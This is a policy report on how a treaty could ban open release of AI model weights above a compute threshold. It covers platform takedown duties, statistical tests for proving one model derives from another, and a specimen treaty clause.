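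SB 1000 contains a notice procedure that a release ban could borrow, although it concerns licensees and not hosts. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a provider that knows an identifiable licensee has modified its system to break the rules has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. After a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and offering it, and must report what it did. If the licensee doesn't, the provider must tell the state's attorney general. The provider has no duty to look for violations.

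The option of notifying the licensee matters for open models. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs had objected that the earlier rule requiring providers to revoke licences conflicted with open-source licences, because those are perpetual and irrevocable. Kühn (2026), in *Another Reason to Give Up GitHub!*, replied that GitHub had misrepresented how free-software licences work and that these AI systems are not free software. A release ban can avoid this argument by making the duty to remove a model independent of its licence.

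### Hosts under Section 230 and the British offence

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Weights that a user uploads look like such information, so the hosting platform would have a good case for protection. A plaintiff could argue that a model is a tool and that the claim has nothing to do with speech. This argument is stronger if the platform also runs the model for visitors, because it then helps to produce the output. The text of Section 230 does not settle the question.

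Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it, so a platform might use it to challenge California's hosting duty. It is a much smaller obstacle to a treaty, because it does not affect federal criminal law and Congress could include an exception to Section 230 in the statute that puts the treaty into effect.

The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI image generator built or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. The bill protects a host that did not know it was storing such a model and removes it promptly after finding out, much as European law does.

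That offence depends on what the model is for. A model made to produce abuse images has no legitimate public use, so a host that finds one doesn't need to weigh its benefits against its harms. Hugging Face makes a similar distinction when it likens models designed for harassment or intimate deepfakes to malware. A model above a release threshold may have thousands of harmless users and no harmful purpose, and its page may not look suspicious. A host can remove it promptly only if someone else has already established that it is above the threshold.

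### Refusing models already known to be banned

Once the authorities have banned a model, a hosting platform can refuse to accept it again. The simplest method uses a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. The authorities publish the hashes of banned files, and the platform checks the hash of each upload against the list. This costs almost nothing and hardly ever blocks the wrong file, because two different files almost never have the same hash.

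A list of hashes is also very easy to avoid. If B changes one of its model's billions of weights by a tiny amount, the hash changes completely but the model works as before. A quantised copy would also get past the list, even if nobody meant to evade it. H could look for near-copies by comparing the weights themselves, using the technical tests in the next section, but it would then need a rule for how similar two models must be to count as a match. Mistakes would again harm publishers, particularly those who had built a harmless model on the same base as a banned one.

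The duty should apply even to small platforms when a file matches the list exactly. Only large platforms should have to search for near-copies.

### Screening popular uploads

Platforms know which models people download, so a regulator might ask them to test the popular ones. The deepfake figures suggest that this would miss most deepfake models. The 35,000 models were downloaded 15 million times in total, so at most 1,500 of them can have reached 10,000 downloads. A platform that tested models only after 10,000 downloads would therefore have missed at least 33,500 of them, or about 96 per cent.

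Deepfake models may be unusually scattered, since a model of one person interests few people. A very capable language model would attract more attention, but screening would start only after 10,000 people had a copy. That is a serious flaw in a ban that exists because nobody can recall released weights.

H would do better to choose models for screening by size, declared spending and how close the base model came to the threshold. Suppose this leaves 1,000 uploads a year, five of which are above the threshold. H runs the earlier $10,000 test on each, at a total cost of $10 million. The test detects 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags two per cent of lawful ones, so it catches four of the five dangerous models and also flags about 20 lawful ones. Because five out of every six flagged models are lawful, H should hold them for a fuller test rather than delete them. At $1 million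 each, 24 full tests would cost another $24 million.

H would probably pass the cost on to its users or stop offering free hosting for large models. Smaller platforms might stop accepting such models, which would leave one or two companies hosting most open releases.

### Testing before hosting

The heaviest duty for a hosting platform would be to test every model before publishing it. If the platform had to run the tests itself and were liable for wrong results, it would refuse any model it had doubts about, because it earns little from any one upload and a single mistake could cost it millions.

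Much of this expense is unnecessary if the publisher already has to test large modifications. H could ask for the tester's certificate and check that the hash on it matches the uploaded file. The hash works well here because any change to the file after the test would break the match. H would need a certificate only for models above the size cut-off or the spending limit, so the Welsh poetry adapter would go online at once. H would be liable for publishing without a required certificate but not for a tester's mistake.

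A publisher could understate its spending and claim that it needs no certificate. The hosting platform would usually be unable to tell, and the publisher should be liable for the false claim.

The duties differ most in how long they let B's model stay online. Suppose people download it 500 times a day from 1 September, and the government laboratory reports on 1 November, 61 days later.

| Duty on H | When H stops the downloads | Downloads by then |
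|---|---|---|
| Declared lineage only | Never | No limit |
| Removal within 96 hours of an official notice | Day 65 | 32,500 |
| Checking files against the banned list, updated daily | Day 61 | 30,500 |
| Screening after 10,000 downloads, with a ten-day test | Day 30 | 15,000 |
| Certificate required before hosting | Before the first download | 0 |

The banned list stops B's model on day 61 only if H checks the files it already hosts as well as new uploads. The figure in the screening row also depends on the test working and on H leaving the model online during the test. If H gated the model during the test, the figure would fall to 10,000.

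Requiring a certificate should be the main duty for large models, because it costs hosting platforms far less than screening and stops a banned release before anyone has a copy. Platforms would still need to remove banned models that get through once they are notified of them.

### Mirrors, file-sharing networks and hosts abroad

When a platform removes a model, every earlier download remains, and anyone who has one can put up a mirror, a copy on another website. If one downloader in 1,000 did so, B's 30,500 downloads would lead to about 30 mirrors. The AI reporter Tony Peng argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers.

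In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that even bad actors need somewhere to get the weights and somewhere to run them. They would have to use a platform such as Hugging Face or rent servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can regulate all of these companies. A ban would push dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would not want them. He points out that governments ban guns and pirated films even though some people ignore the law.

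Removing model files from platforms is more like fighting piracy than confiscating guns. If platforms delete half the copies of a file, the other half can still supply everyone, whereas confiscating half the guns in a country leaves fewer for criminals to buy. Laws against piracy have made copying less convenient without ending it.

People can also share weights without a platform. In a peer-to-peer network, each person who downloads a file sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central server for a court to shut down. Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok model this way by posting a link on the social network X. Hugging Face concedes that updating or removing such a model usually depends on other channels. A court could still order websites to delete the link, but some would not comply.

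MacCarthy's argument is stronger for very large models. Stored at 4 bits per weight, a model with two trillion parameters takes up a terabyte. Downloading it takes about 22 hours on a 100-megabit connection, and holding it in memory takes at least 13 H100 chips, which most people would have to rent. A seven-billion-parameter model takes up 3.5 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop, so no platform or cloud company needs to be involved after the first download. If distillation puts a dangerous ability into a model that small, removing the model from platforms will be much less effective.

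Cloud companies do not normally inspect what their customers run. A duty to do so would affect every business that keeps private data on rented servers. Cloud companies could compare files with the list of banned models, but that would find only exact copies.

MacCarthy accepts that hosts outside American jurisdiction are the real enforcement problem. He proposes cooperating with China and making compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling any model in the United States. That condition could influence Moonshot, which has American customers to lose, but not an anonymous uploader using a server in a country that never joined the treaty. Other governments could block that site, but a new one can appear the next day.

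For a dangerous model, most of a platform's value to a ban therefore comes from what it does in the hours before publication. Removing the model later still helps, because people without the skill or patience to look elsewhere can no longer get it, and the platform stops recommending it. But removal works only while the platform can recognise the model. Someone who takes a copy from a mirror can fine-tune it slightly, rename it and upload it to H again with a different base model listed on its page.

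## Proving that one model derives from another

In the earlier example, A used 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model, and B's fine-tuning took the total past a threshold of 10^25. Suppose B then renames the model and describes the upload as "trained from scratch". A cumulative count can be enforced against B only if somebody can show that B started from A's weights.

A publisher may also have a reason to claim an ancestor falsely. If A's base has passed a fixed-budget test, cheap derivatives of it need no test of their own, so someone with a new, untested model could pass it off as a light fine-tune of A's base. To catch either lie, the authorities have to compare the models directly.

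### Gaps in the declared lineage

Hugging Face gives uploaders an optional field for naming the base model, but nobody verifies what they enter. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite a count in which more than 60 per cent of the platform's models had no documented parent. The platform held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, so at that rate more than 1.7 million would have no documented parent. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that only 7.1 per cent of models declare their training data.

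Licences should provide a second source of evidence of derivation, because even permissive ones require anyone who redistributes a work to keep the notice naming its author. But Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 4,077 permissively labelled models and found that 95.8 per cent lacked the licence text. Only about 28 per cent of models trained on datasets with complete notices preserved those notices. People had liked the models in the study and built them into software, so obscure uploads are probably no better.

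Even careful publishers make mistakes in documenting their models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence that a model researchers commonly use to study training was trained on a different version of its dataset than its documentation states.

### Comparing two sets of weights

Under a ban on open release, the inspector can download the suspect model, because its publisher has made the weights public. If A's weights are public too, the inspector can compare the two sets of weights directly.

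Training starts from random weights, and fine-tuning leaves much of a model's internal arrangement in place. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use this to test whether two models began from separate random weights. For one layer, the test pairs each unit in the first model with the most similar unit in the second. If B started from A's weights, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is random. The statistic is a rank correlation:

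r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position between a unit and its partner. If a layer had four units and only the last two were swapped, r would be 0.8. A layer of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 11,008 units, so r would rarely exceed 0.03 by chance. The researchers convert r into a p-value, the probability that independent models would line up at least this well, and combine the results from all the layers.

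The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the same architecture, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One derivative had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5 per cent of the original training budget, so the test can still work on modifications larger than the EU's one-third threshold. The inspector sets the false-positive rate by choosing a p-value cut-off. At a cut-off of one in 10,000, the test should wrongly link one in 10,000 unrelated pairs.

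That guarantee depends on assumptions about how the original developer trained its model. The test can also miss a derivative if somebody has rearranged its weights without changing its answers. Zhu and colleagues built a more robust version for such cases, which also works across different architectures. It gave values near zero for every related pair and values spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 unrelated pairs, as p-values should be for unrelated models. It still worked after the researchers retrained single layers from scratch, but it has no mathematical guarantee against false positives.

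A link between two models does not show which came first. If B and C each fine-tuned A's base model and the authorities banned C's version, the test would link B's model to the banned one, although B never used C's model. The inspector therefore has to compare both with A's base model and check the dates. Some methods try to reconstruct the family tree from the weights. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) tried one on image models and found that subtle differences between models derived from the same parent were hard to detect.

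Two independent researchers, Bin Adil and Aamir, offer a check that reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a seven-billion-parameter model instead of about 15 gigabytes. It compares samples of the weights, and statistics calculated from them, with stored samples from 37 known base models. In a trial with eight candidate parents, it identified the correct parent for all 13 derivatives and wrongly linked none of 107 unrelated pairs. The result is encouraging, but no errors in 107 trials is compatible with a true error rate of almost 3 per cent, and the researchers were testing their own tool.

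The same samples can reveal what went into a merge. If y is a sample from the merged model and x₁, x₂ and so on are the matching samples from its possible parents, the tool finds the shares α that best fit

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, with the shares adding up to 1

For one merge, the publisher had listed the parent models' shares as 36, 34 and 30 per cent, and the tool estimated them at 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1. From these estimates, the authorities would know whose training runs to count. But the inspector has to supply the candidate parent models. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out one model's true parent, the tool attributed a 44 per cent share to a grandparent.

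Other methods compare what happens inside the models as they process text. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses internal patterns associated with refusing requests, and matched all 76 derivatives tested to the correct base family out of six. These patterns may be a poor choice for enforcing a release ban, since many of the derivatives that worry regulators have had their refusals removed. Comparing models' internals can also lead to false accusations. *SELF* (2025) shows that one such method produced similarity scores as high as 0.68 for unrelated models on one set of texts. A rival could pick texts that make B's model look copied, so the inspector should choose the texts before seeing either model.

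### Tests that need only the model's answers

Sometimes an inspector can only send prompts to a model, for instance when a company seems to be running a banned model behind its website. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give the suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts and count how often both choose the same next token. They repeat this with unrelated "control" models for comparison.

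Suppose the suspect agrees with A's base on 900 of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 750. Chance would produce a gap that large about seven times in a million. But this only shows that the suspect resembles A's base more than it does the controls, and models can also be alike because their developers used similar data.

On collections of more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the test's positive results were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the derivatives. Sending more prompts uncovered more derivatives but also more accidental resemblances. Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of controls, and with only four picked at random from the more varied collection, fewer than 10 per cent of the positive results were correct.

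Comparing models' answers can mislead. Zhu and colleagues found that the predictions of CodeLlama, a derivative of Llama 2, differed more from its parent's than the predictions of two independently trained models differed from each other. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which compares models by the first token of their answers, assigned 59.5 per cent of 163 models to the right family, against 18.4 per cent by chance. That accuracy is high enough to help investigators decide which models to examine, but too low to support an accusation.

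Kuditipudi and colleagues have a much stronger test for inspectors who can obtain the original developer's training records. Training leaves a slightly stronger trace of recent examples than of earlier ones. If A shuffled its data before training, only a model that descends from A's run should show a trace of that order. The inspector measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each of A's examples and correlates it with the example's position in the training order. The correlation is usually between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 could easily be chance over 10,000 examples, but over a million it is about ten standard errors from zero.

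The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned models. The p-value was at most one in a hundred million for all but six, and the three weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. As with the first test by Zhu and colleagues, the false-positive rate follows from the mathematics.

The drawback is that developers may refuse to disclose their data, though Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest using only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. A treaty should also require A to deposit a hash of the order before release. Otherwise A could wait for B's model, sort its own examples to fit that model, and present the result as the original order.

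### Finding the teacher of a distilled model

Comparing weights cannot identify a distilled model's teacher, because the student contains none of the teacher's weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), another study of weight comparisons, counts six distilled students among its unrelated pairs.

A teacher model's owner can make distillation easier to prove by watermarking the teacher's outputs. A secret key makes the teacher slightly favour certain tokens in each context, and a student trained on the text picks up the same preference. *TextSeal* (2026) detects this by running the student on passages of the teacher's text and testing whether its next-token predictions favour the key's tokens more than chance would predict.

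Watermarked text can leave a detectable trace in the student even when it makes up little of the training data. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) reports p-values below 10^−5 when only 1 per cent of the training data was watermarked, provided the tester had the watermarked text. E can supply that text if it has kept records of what it sent to F. Training only an adapter leaves a weaker trace, but still a detectable one. In *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), the p-value was about 10^−32 after full fine-tuning and 10^−11 with an adapter.

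Two studies from October 2026 extend these results. *Watermark Basins* (2026) covers up to 100 students of each of four teachers and reports detecting 96 to 100 per cent of them, at a cut-off intended to allow 5 per cent false positives. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) found that a mark reached students that had received only the teacher's scores, not its text. Such a mark would cover the kind of grading Anthropic accused DeepSeek of obtaining from Claude.

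Without a watermark, an inspector can look for similarity to a teacher. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier version of itself. For each candidate teacher, the score is

score = earlier version's loss on the teacher's text − student's loss on the same text

A high score means that the student has become better at predicting that teacher. The method reports distillation when the margin between the top candidate teacher and the runner-up is clearly above a threshold on two sets of prompts. If the top candidate scores 0.30 and the runner-up 0.10, the margin is 0.20.

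Rawat and colleagues identified the true teacher almost every time when they knew it was on their list of candidates. Deciding whether a model had been distilled at all was harder. Their method detected distillation in 13 of 19 student models they had made themselves. When they took the true teacher off the list, the method wrongly identified another candidate as the teacher for none of the 19 students if it had been calibrated on the true teacher, and for five if it had not. It detected distillation in six of seven real models that had learned from R1.

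The method is least useful in the most politically important disputes. When the researchers kept only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, they could no longer identify R1 as the teacher. Many companies with closed models hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary.

Every test in this section gets weaker as people change a model more heavily, whether to disguise it or for ordinary reasons, so a test that finds no link does not prove that two models are independent. Nikolić and colleagues point out that changes extreme enough to hide a model's parent would usually cost nearly as much as training from scratch. That partly protects a compute threshold, because the publisher's own run then becomes large enough to count.

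### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

In July 2025, an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the attention weights varied in each layer of both models and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two sets of measurements. According to the group, unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7, and derivatives score above 0.9.

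Huawei denied that its model derived from another. The analysis then disappeared from its online repository, no neutral body repeated the calculation, and the dispute ended without a finding. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that people argued about the score of 0.927 for days before they saw the scores of unrelated model pairs for comparison.

The 0.927 figure was suspicious enough to justify an investigation. But it was a single statistic from an accuser nobody could question, and the range for unrelated models did not establish how often two unrelated models might score that high by chance. A treaty's technical body could have run several different tests on the weights, asked Huawei for its training records and published the results.

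### False positives across a whole platform

A test that is reliable enough for one dispute can be very unreliable when a platform runs it on every upload. Suppose the platform checks 100,000 uploads against one banned model, and 100 of them derive from it. A test that detects 90 per cent of derivatives and has a 1 per cent false-positive rate would flag 90 of those 100, along with 999 of the 99,900 other uploads. About eleven out of every twelve flagged uploads would therefore not derive from the banned model.

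| False-positive rate | Innocent uploads flagged | True derivatives flagged | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 90 | 99% |

The accuracy that Nikolić and colleagues report wouldn't hold on a platform. In the larger of their two collections, 383 of 531 models were derivatives, so far fewer models could be wrongly flagged as derivatives than on a platform.

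A longer list of banned models produces more false matches. If H compares each upload with 50 banned models, each comparison has a 1 per cent chance of a false match, and the errors are independent, about 40 per cent of innocent uploads will match at least one. The cut-off has to become stricter as the list grows.

H can screen models using little compute, then test the flagged ones more rigorously. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a screen that runs each model on only 250 inputs and is meant to suggest relationships for closer study. Comparing weights could then clear most of the 999. Using two tests that both compare answers would help less, because shared training data could cause false matches in both.

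A very low false-positive rate is also hard to measure by experiment. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) used 100 marked and 100 unmarked students, too few to distinguish a rate of 1 per cent from one of 0.01 per cent. Showing that a rate is below 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 unrelated pairs with no false positives. Tests whose error rate can be calculated mathematically avoid this problem, as long as their assumptions hold.

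### Proof for a takedown and proof for a penalty

A wrongful takedown can be reversed but a release cannot, so a takedown should require only a finding that descent is more likely than not. In the example above, one positive test meets that standard on its own only if the test's false-positive rate is below about 0.09 per cent. A flag from a quick screen falls well short, and should lead only to a request for records and perhaps a short restriction on downloads.

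The order to remove the file should come after a neutral laboratory has compared the weights, and the publisher should get the results and a quick chance to reply. An honest publisher can usually answer a false accusation with records, because training a model like A's from scratch costs about $8 million at MIRI's rough price and leaves invoices, logs and intermediate copies of the weights.

A penalty needs much stronger proof, comparable to the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Two tests that work in different ways should agree, and at least one should have a known false-positive rate far below one in 100,000. The first test by Zhu and colleagues and the one based on training order can both achieve such a rate. Evidence of similarity to a teacher cannot, so it should be used only to trigger a capability test. A watermark could support a penalty if the teacher's owner had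 deposited the key with the laboratory in advance, since the owner is often the accuser.

Even conclusive proof that B's model derives from A's does not prove that B broke the law. B may have downloaded the model from C, who had removed A's name and claimed to have trained it from scratch. The prosecutor still has to show that B lied about the model's origin or skipped a test it knew it needed. Download records and messages are better evidence of this than the weights.

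## Writing the treaty clause and testing it on six cases

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so each state has to pass its own laws to fine B or order H to delete a file. Scher and colleagues point to two American precedents. Congress passed a statute in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

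If a treaty says only that each state shall prevent open release above a threshold, each state decides for itself whom to bind. This recreates the gap described in the first section, where A, B and H all escape liability in three countries that have ratified the ban. A release clause must therefore name the publisher, the original developer and the platform, and require every state to give each of them the same duties.

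### What existing drafts say about publication

In MIRI's draft, each state promises not to carry out training runs above the limits and not to permit them within its jurisdiction. This promise applies whether or not the developer publishes its model. Open weights appear in the commentary as a reason for limiting later modifications.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits on training and no clause on publishing weights. Its closest provision forbids states to share "Banned Research", including by hosting or publishing it. An international agency would decide what to ban from a wider category that includes any method of making AI training more effective or cheaper. The agency could therefore ban a paper describing the $25 method of Akgül and colleagues, but a derivative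 made with that method could stay online.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) comes closer to a release ban. States would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above 10^24 FLOP. "Transfer" surely covers publishing weights. "Possession" goes much further, because many models above that threshold are already public, and everyone with a copy would be breaking the law as soon as the ban took effect.

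Miotti's draft does not mention fine-tuned, merged or distilled models. It bases the threshold on the compute "required to develop" a system, which could mean the whole lineage or only the last developer's share, so B could still argue that A's operations do not count. The draft would also require states to prepare emergency plans to stop a dangerous model from spreading, but its example, cutting off access to a company's online service, would not affect weights people have already downloaded.

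*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require audits of the model and of the developer's security and management when development exceeds a compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The paper also notes that researchers disagree about whether a compute threshold should count only a model's initial training or later improvements too. If only the initial training counts, no amount of fine-tuning can take a model over the threshold.

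Most of the proposals in Scholefield and colleagues' review regulate development rather than release. Some would allow models above a second threshold only in a single international laboratory. That would end lawful open release above that threshold as long as the laboratory kept its weights private, but a treaty would still need a rule for public models that other people modify past the threshold.

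Plans that explicitly target open weights tend to single out models by country. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* reports that in July 2026 policymakers in Washington were considering steps that would in practice cut Americans off from Chinese open models, much as Senator Josh Hawley had proposed earlier. It asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe.

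A disclosure rule would be milder than a ban but has the same difficulty. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials have discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose the Chinese models they use. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The rule would have to specify whether a company must also disclose its use of an American product built on a Chinese base model, such as Cursor's Composer 2.

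### Changing the threshold in an emergency

Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and either can veto.

The If Anyone Builds It draft also has a thirty-day limit but gives the decision to a council of 15 states. The council tries to reach consensus for 24 hours and then decides by a majority of those present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes can be enough.

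The thirty-day limit suits training better than publication. Suppose the release threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the technical body lowers it to 8 × 10^24 on 1 May because someone has found a much cheaper way to fine-tune models. If A has a model at 9 × 10^24 ready for release, it must wait. If one of the two governments vetoes the change, A can publish on 31 May, and nobody can undo that release, whereas inspectors who let a training run resume can still stop it the following week. Governments also have an obvious reason to veto the change when their own companies want to publish.

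The treaty could reverse the default, keeping a lowered threshold in force until the Council votes to raise it. This would protect against irreversible releases, but it would also let one official halt releases indefinitely, which neither the United States nor China is likely to accept. A first period of ninety days would be easier to agree on and would give testers time to examine the affected models.

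Routine changes can go more slowly. Under Miotti's proposal, states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, while Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who want revisions as often as every couple of months. Either schedule is faster than amending a treaty, and in the If Anyone Builds It draft, a single state can block an amendment to the main text. The numbers therefore belong in an annex that the technical body can change, and the main text should assign duties.

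### A specimen clause

The following clause is an illustration written for this report. It combines the rules suggested in earlier sections, and all its numbers are placeholders.

> 1\. **Definition.** A derivative is any model, or any file of weights that users combine with a model, made by changing or combining another model's weights, or by training on outputs collected from another model for that purpose.
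>
> 2\. **Measure.** A model is above the threshold if its cumulative compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, or if it scores 60 or more on the agreed capability test with its refusals removed. Cumulative compute counts every training run in the lineage once. It includes the compute used to write or score training examples, but not the compute used to train a teacher model. An adapter counts together with the base model on which its maker trained it, and with any other base that its publisher recommends or knows would take it above the threshold. For a merged model, the added compute is the total minus that of its largest parent, and the last tested version is the latest one that all its parents share.
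>
> 3\. **Publisher.** Each Party shall prohibit its nationals, and everyone within its jurisdiction, from publishing a derivative above the threshold. This does not cover a derivative that adds less than 10^22 FLOP to a lawfully public model, unless the change raises a score below 60 to 60 or more, or raises a score already at 60 or more by more than five points. The publisher shall obtain an independent test before publication if (a) modifications since the last tested version cost more than $1 million in total, or an unknown amount; (b) the derivative uses the weights of a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP that has not passed the test in paragraph 4; or (c) the publisher has reason to believe that the derivative is above the threshold. No Party shall fine a publisher for a score discovered later if the publisher obtained every required test and declared the lineage honestly.
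>
> 4\. **Original developer.** Before publishing a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the original developer shall have an independent tester spend up to $1 million trying to raise it above the threshold. The developer shall not publish if the best score reaches 60. It shall give the tester all its results, and publish the model's training compute and the outcome of the test. Training that it arranged with others before release counts as its own. A developer that breaks these duties shares liability for any derivative made within the test budget. A developer that sells access to a closed model above the threshold shall take reasonable precautions against the mass collection of outputs for training, and report what it detects.
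>
> 5\. **Platform.** A hosting platform shall record the declared lineage of every upload. It shall not offer a model above the size cut-off without either a certificate for that exact file or the name of a tested base model whose test budget covers it. It shall remove a model within 96 hours of an official notice and refuse identical copies. It is not liable for a false declaration or a tester's mistake unless it knew of it.
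>
> 6\. **Discovery after release.** If an authority finds a public model above the threshold, it shall notify platforms and the other Parties, and cheap derivatives of that model lose their exemption from testing. If the technical body lowers the threshold, publishers and platforms have 14 days to remove files that have become unlawful. No Party shall punish anyone for a publication that was lawful at the time. A developer that learns of a modification, within the test budget, that takes its model above the threshold shall report it within 72 hours.

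The pass mark in paragraph 4 is below 60 to allow for falling costs, as in the worked example of a fixed budget. The size cut-off in paragraph 5 would be about 17 billion parameters, a tenth of the earlier figure, because this threshold is a tenth as high. An annex would have to set out the test itself.

A drafter could word every paragraph differently:

| Paragraph | Main alternative wording | Effect |
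|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition | "A derivative is a modified copy of a model." | Leaves out most students and adapters published alone |
| 2. Measure | "A modification counts if it uses more than a third of the original training compute." | Misses B and the series of five modifiers |
| 3. Publisher | "No one shall knowingly publish a derivative above the threshold." | Gives publishers a reason not to test |
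| 4. Original developer | "The original developer answers for every derivative of its model." | Lets a rival put the developer in breach |
| 5. Platform | "A platform shall remove a model after an official notice." | Allows about 32,500 downloads in the earlier example |
| 6. Discovery | "A new threshold does not affect models that are already public." | Leaves newly dangerous models on their original pages |

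The alternative to paragraph 6 has the strongest case. It would let developers rely on a lawful release staying lawful, and removing a model from a few large platforms does not destroy the other copies. China's draft export rules take much the same approach to technology that is already public. But the alternative would keep a dangerous model easy to find, and protecting the developer from punishment addresses most of the concern about fairness.

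### Whether the United States could license weights

Paragraphs 3 and 4 require some people to obtain a test before they publish. American courts call a rule that makes people get permission before speaking a prior restraint, and they rarely allow one. A treaty cannot give the US government a power that the Constitution denies it, so ratification would not settle whether the requirement is constitutional. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), a study that MIRI supervised, concludes that the Constitution significantly constrains how the government can regulate advanced AI. MIRI calls the study a starting point for later work.

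The case for protecting weights as speech builds on older disputes about software. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, recounts that the State Department refused under its export rules to let Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley doctoral student in mathematics, share an encryption program he had written. A district court held that his paper and the program's source code were both speech, and that the restriction on the paper was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Another Lawfare essay argues that language models are a form of "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule.

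The reply is that programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas, but nobody can read a hundred billion weights. People publish weights mainly so that computers can run them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a model's output is not really a message from one human to another, since a model can express an opinion that neither its user nor its developer holds. But it does not claim that weights fall entirely outside the First Amendment.

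Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. That is sound advice for the specimen clause. Its measurable criteria already limit an official's freedom to block a publisher he dislikes, but the clause also needs a fixed deadline for each decision and a quick appeal to a judge.

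Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, a proposed training run is approved if the agency does not answer within thirty days, but the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. For a release ban, automatic approval would be dangerous and unlimited extension would invite a constitutional challenge. After thirty days without an answer, the publisher should instead be able to ask a judge to decide.

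Leaving written recipes outside the ban also helps, because a scientific paper is much more clearly speech than a file of weights. The research ban in the If Anyone Builds It draft has no such protection. Its notes mention a 1979 case in which the US government tried to stop a magazine from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

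### Small fine-tunes that add up

A's model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Five unrelated people plan to build on it in turn, each adding 8 × 10^23 FLOP to the previous version and publishing the result. The third version would be the first above 10^25 FLOP, so paragraph 3 bars the third person from publishing it. The fourth and fifth people could stay within the compute limit only by starting from A's own model or from the first version.

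The testing rule applies earlier. Each run costs about $800,000 at MIRI's rough price for compute. A's own test covers the first modifier, but the second modifier brings the total to $1.6 million and has to obtain a test. A is not liable if it tested properly and published how much compute it used.

The result is harsh if the third person has only taught the model another language. The new version may score 40 on the capability test, far below 60, and the clause still forbids its release. A more lenient clause would allow the open release of any model above 10^25 FLOP that passed the capability test. Developers would prefer that, but the compute limit would then offer no protection against abilities the test missed.

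It is also unclear what happens when many people make very small changes. Each person can stay below 10^22 FLOP and publish lawfully, even after the total passes 10^25 FLOP. The next person to make a larger change could then be in breach because of compute that strangers used. If the people making small changes were working together, a court should treat their runs as one, but someone would have to prove that they were.

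### An adapter published without its base

B publishes an adapter that raises the score of A's base model from 48 to 63, but doesn't publish the base model itself. The definition covers files that users combine with a model, and paragraph 2 applies the threshold to the adapter and its base together. B has therefore published a derivative above the threshold. If B spent more than $1 million and skipped the test, B can be fined.

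If B used a new method that cost only $50,000, A's test should have covered the adapter and B needed no test of its own. B then owes no fine unless it had reason to suspect the result. The adapter must still be taken down once the authorities find out.

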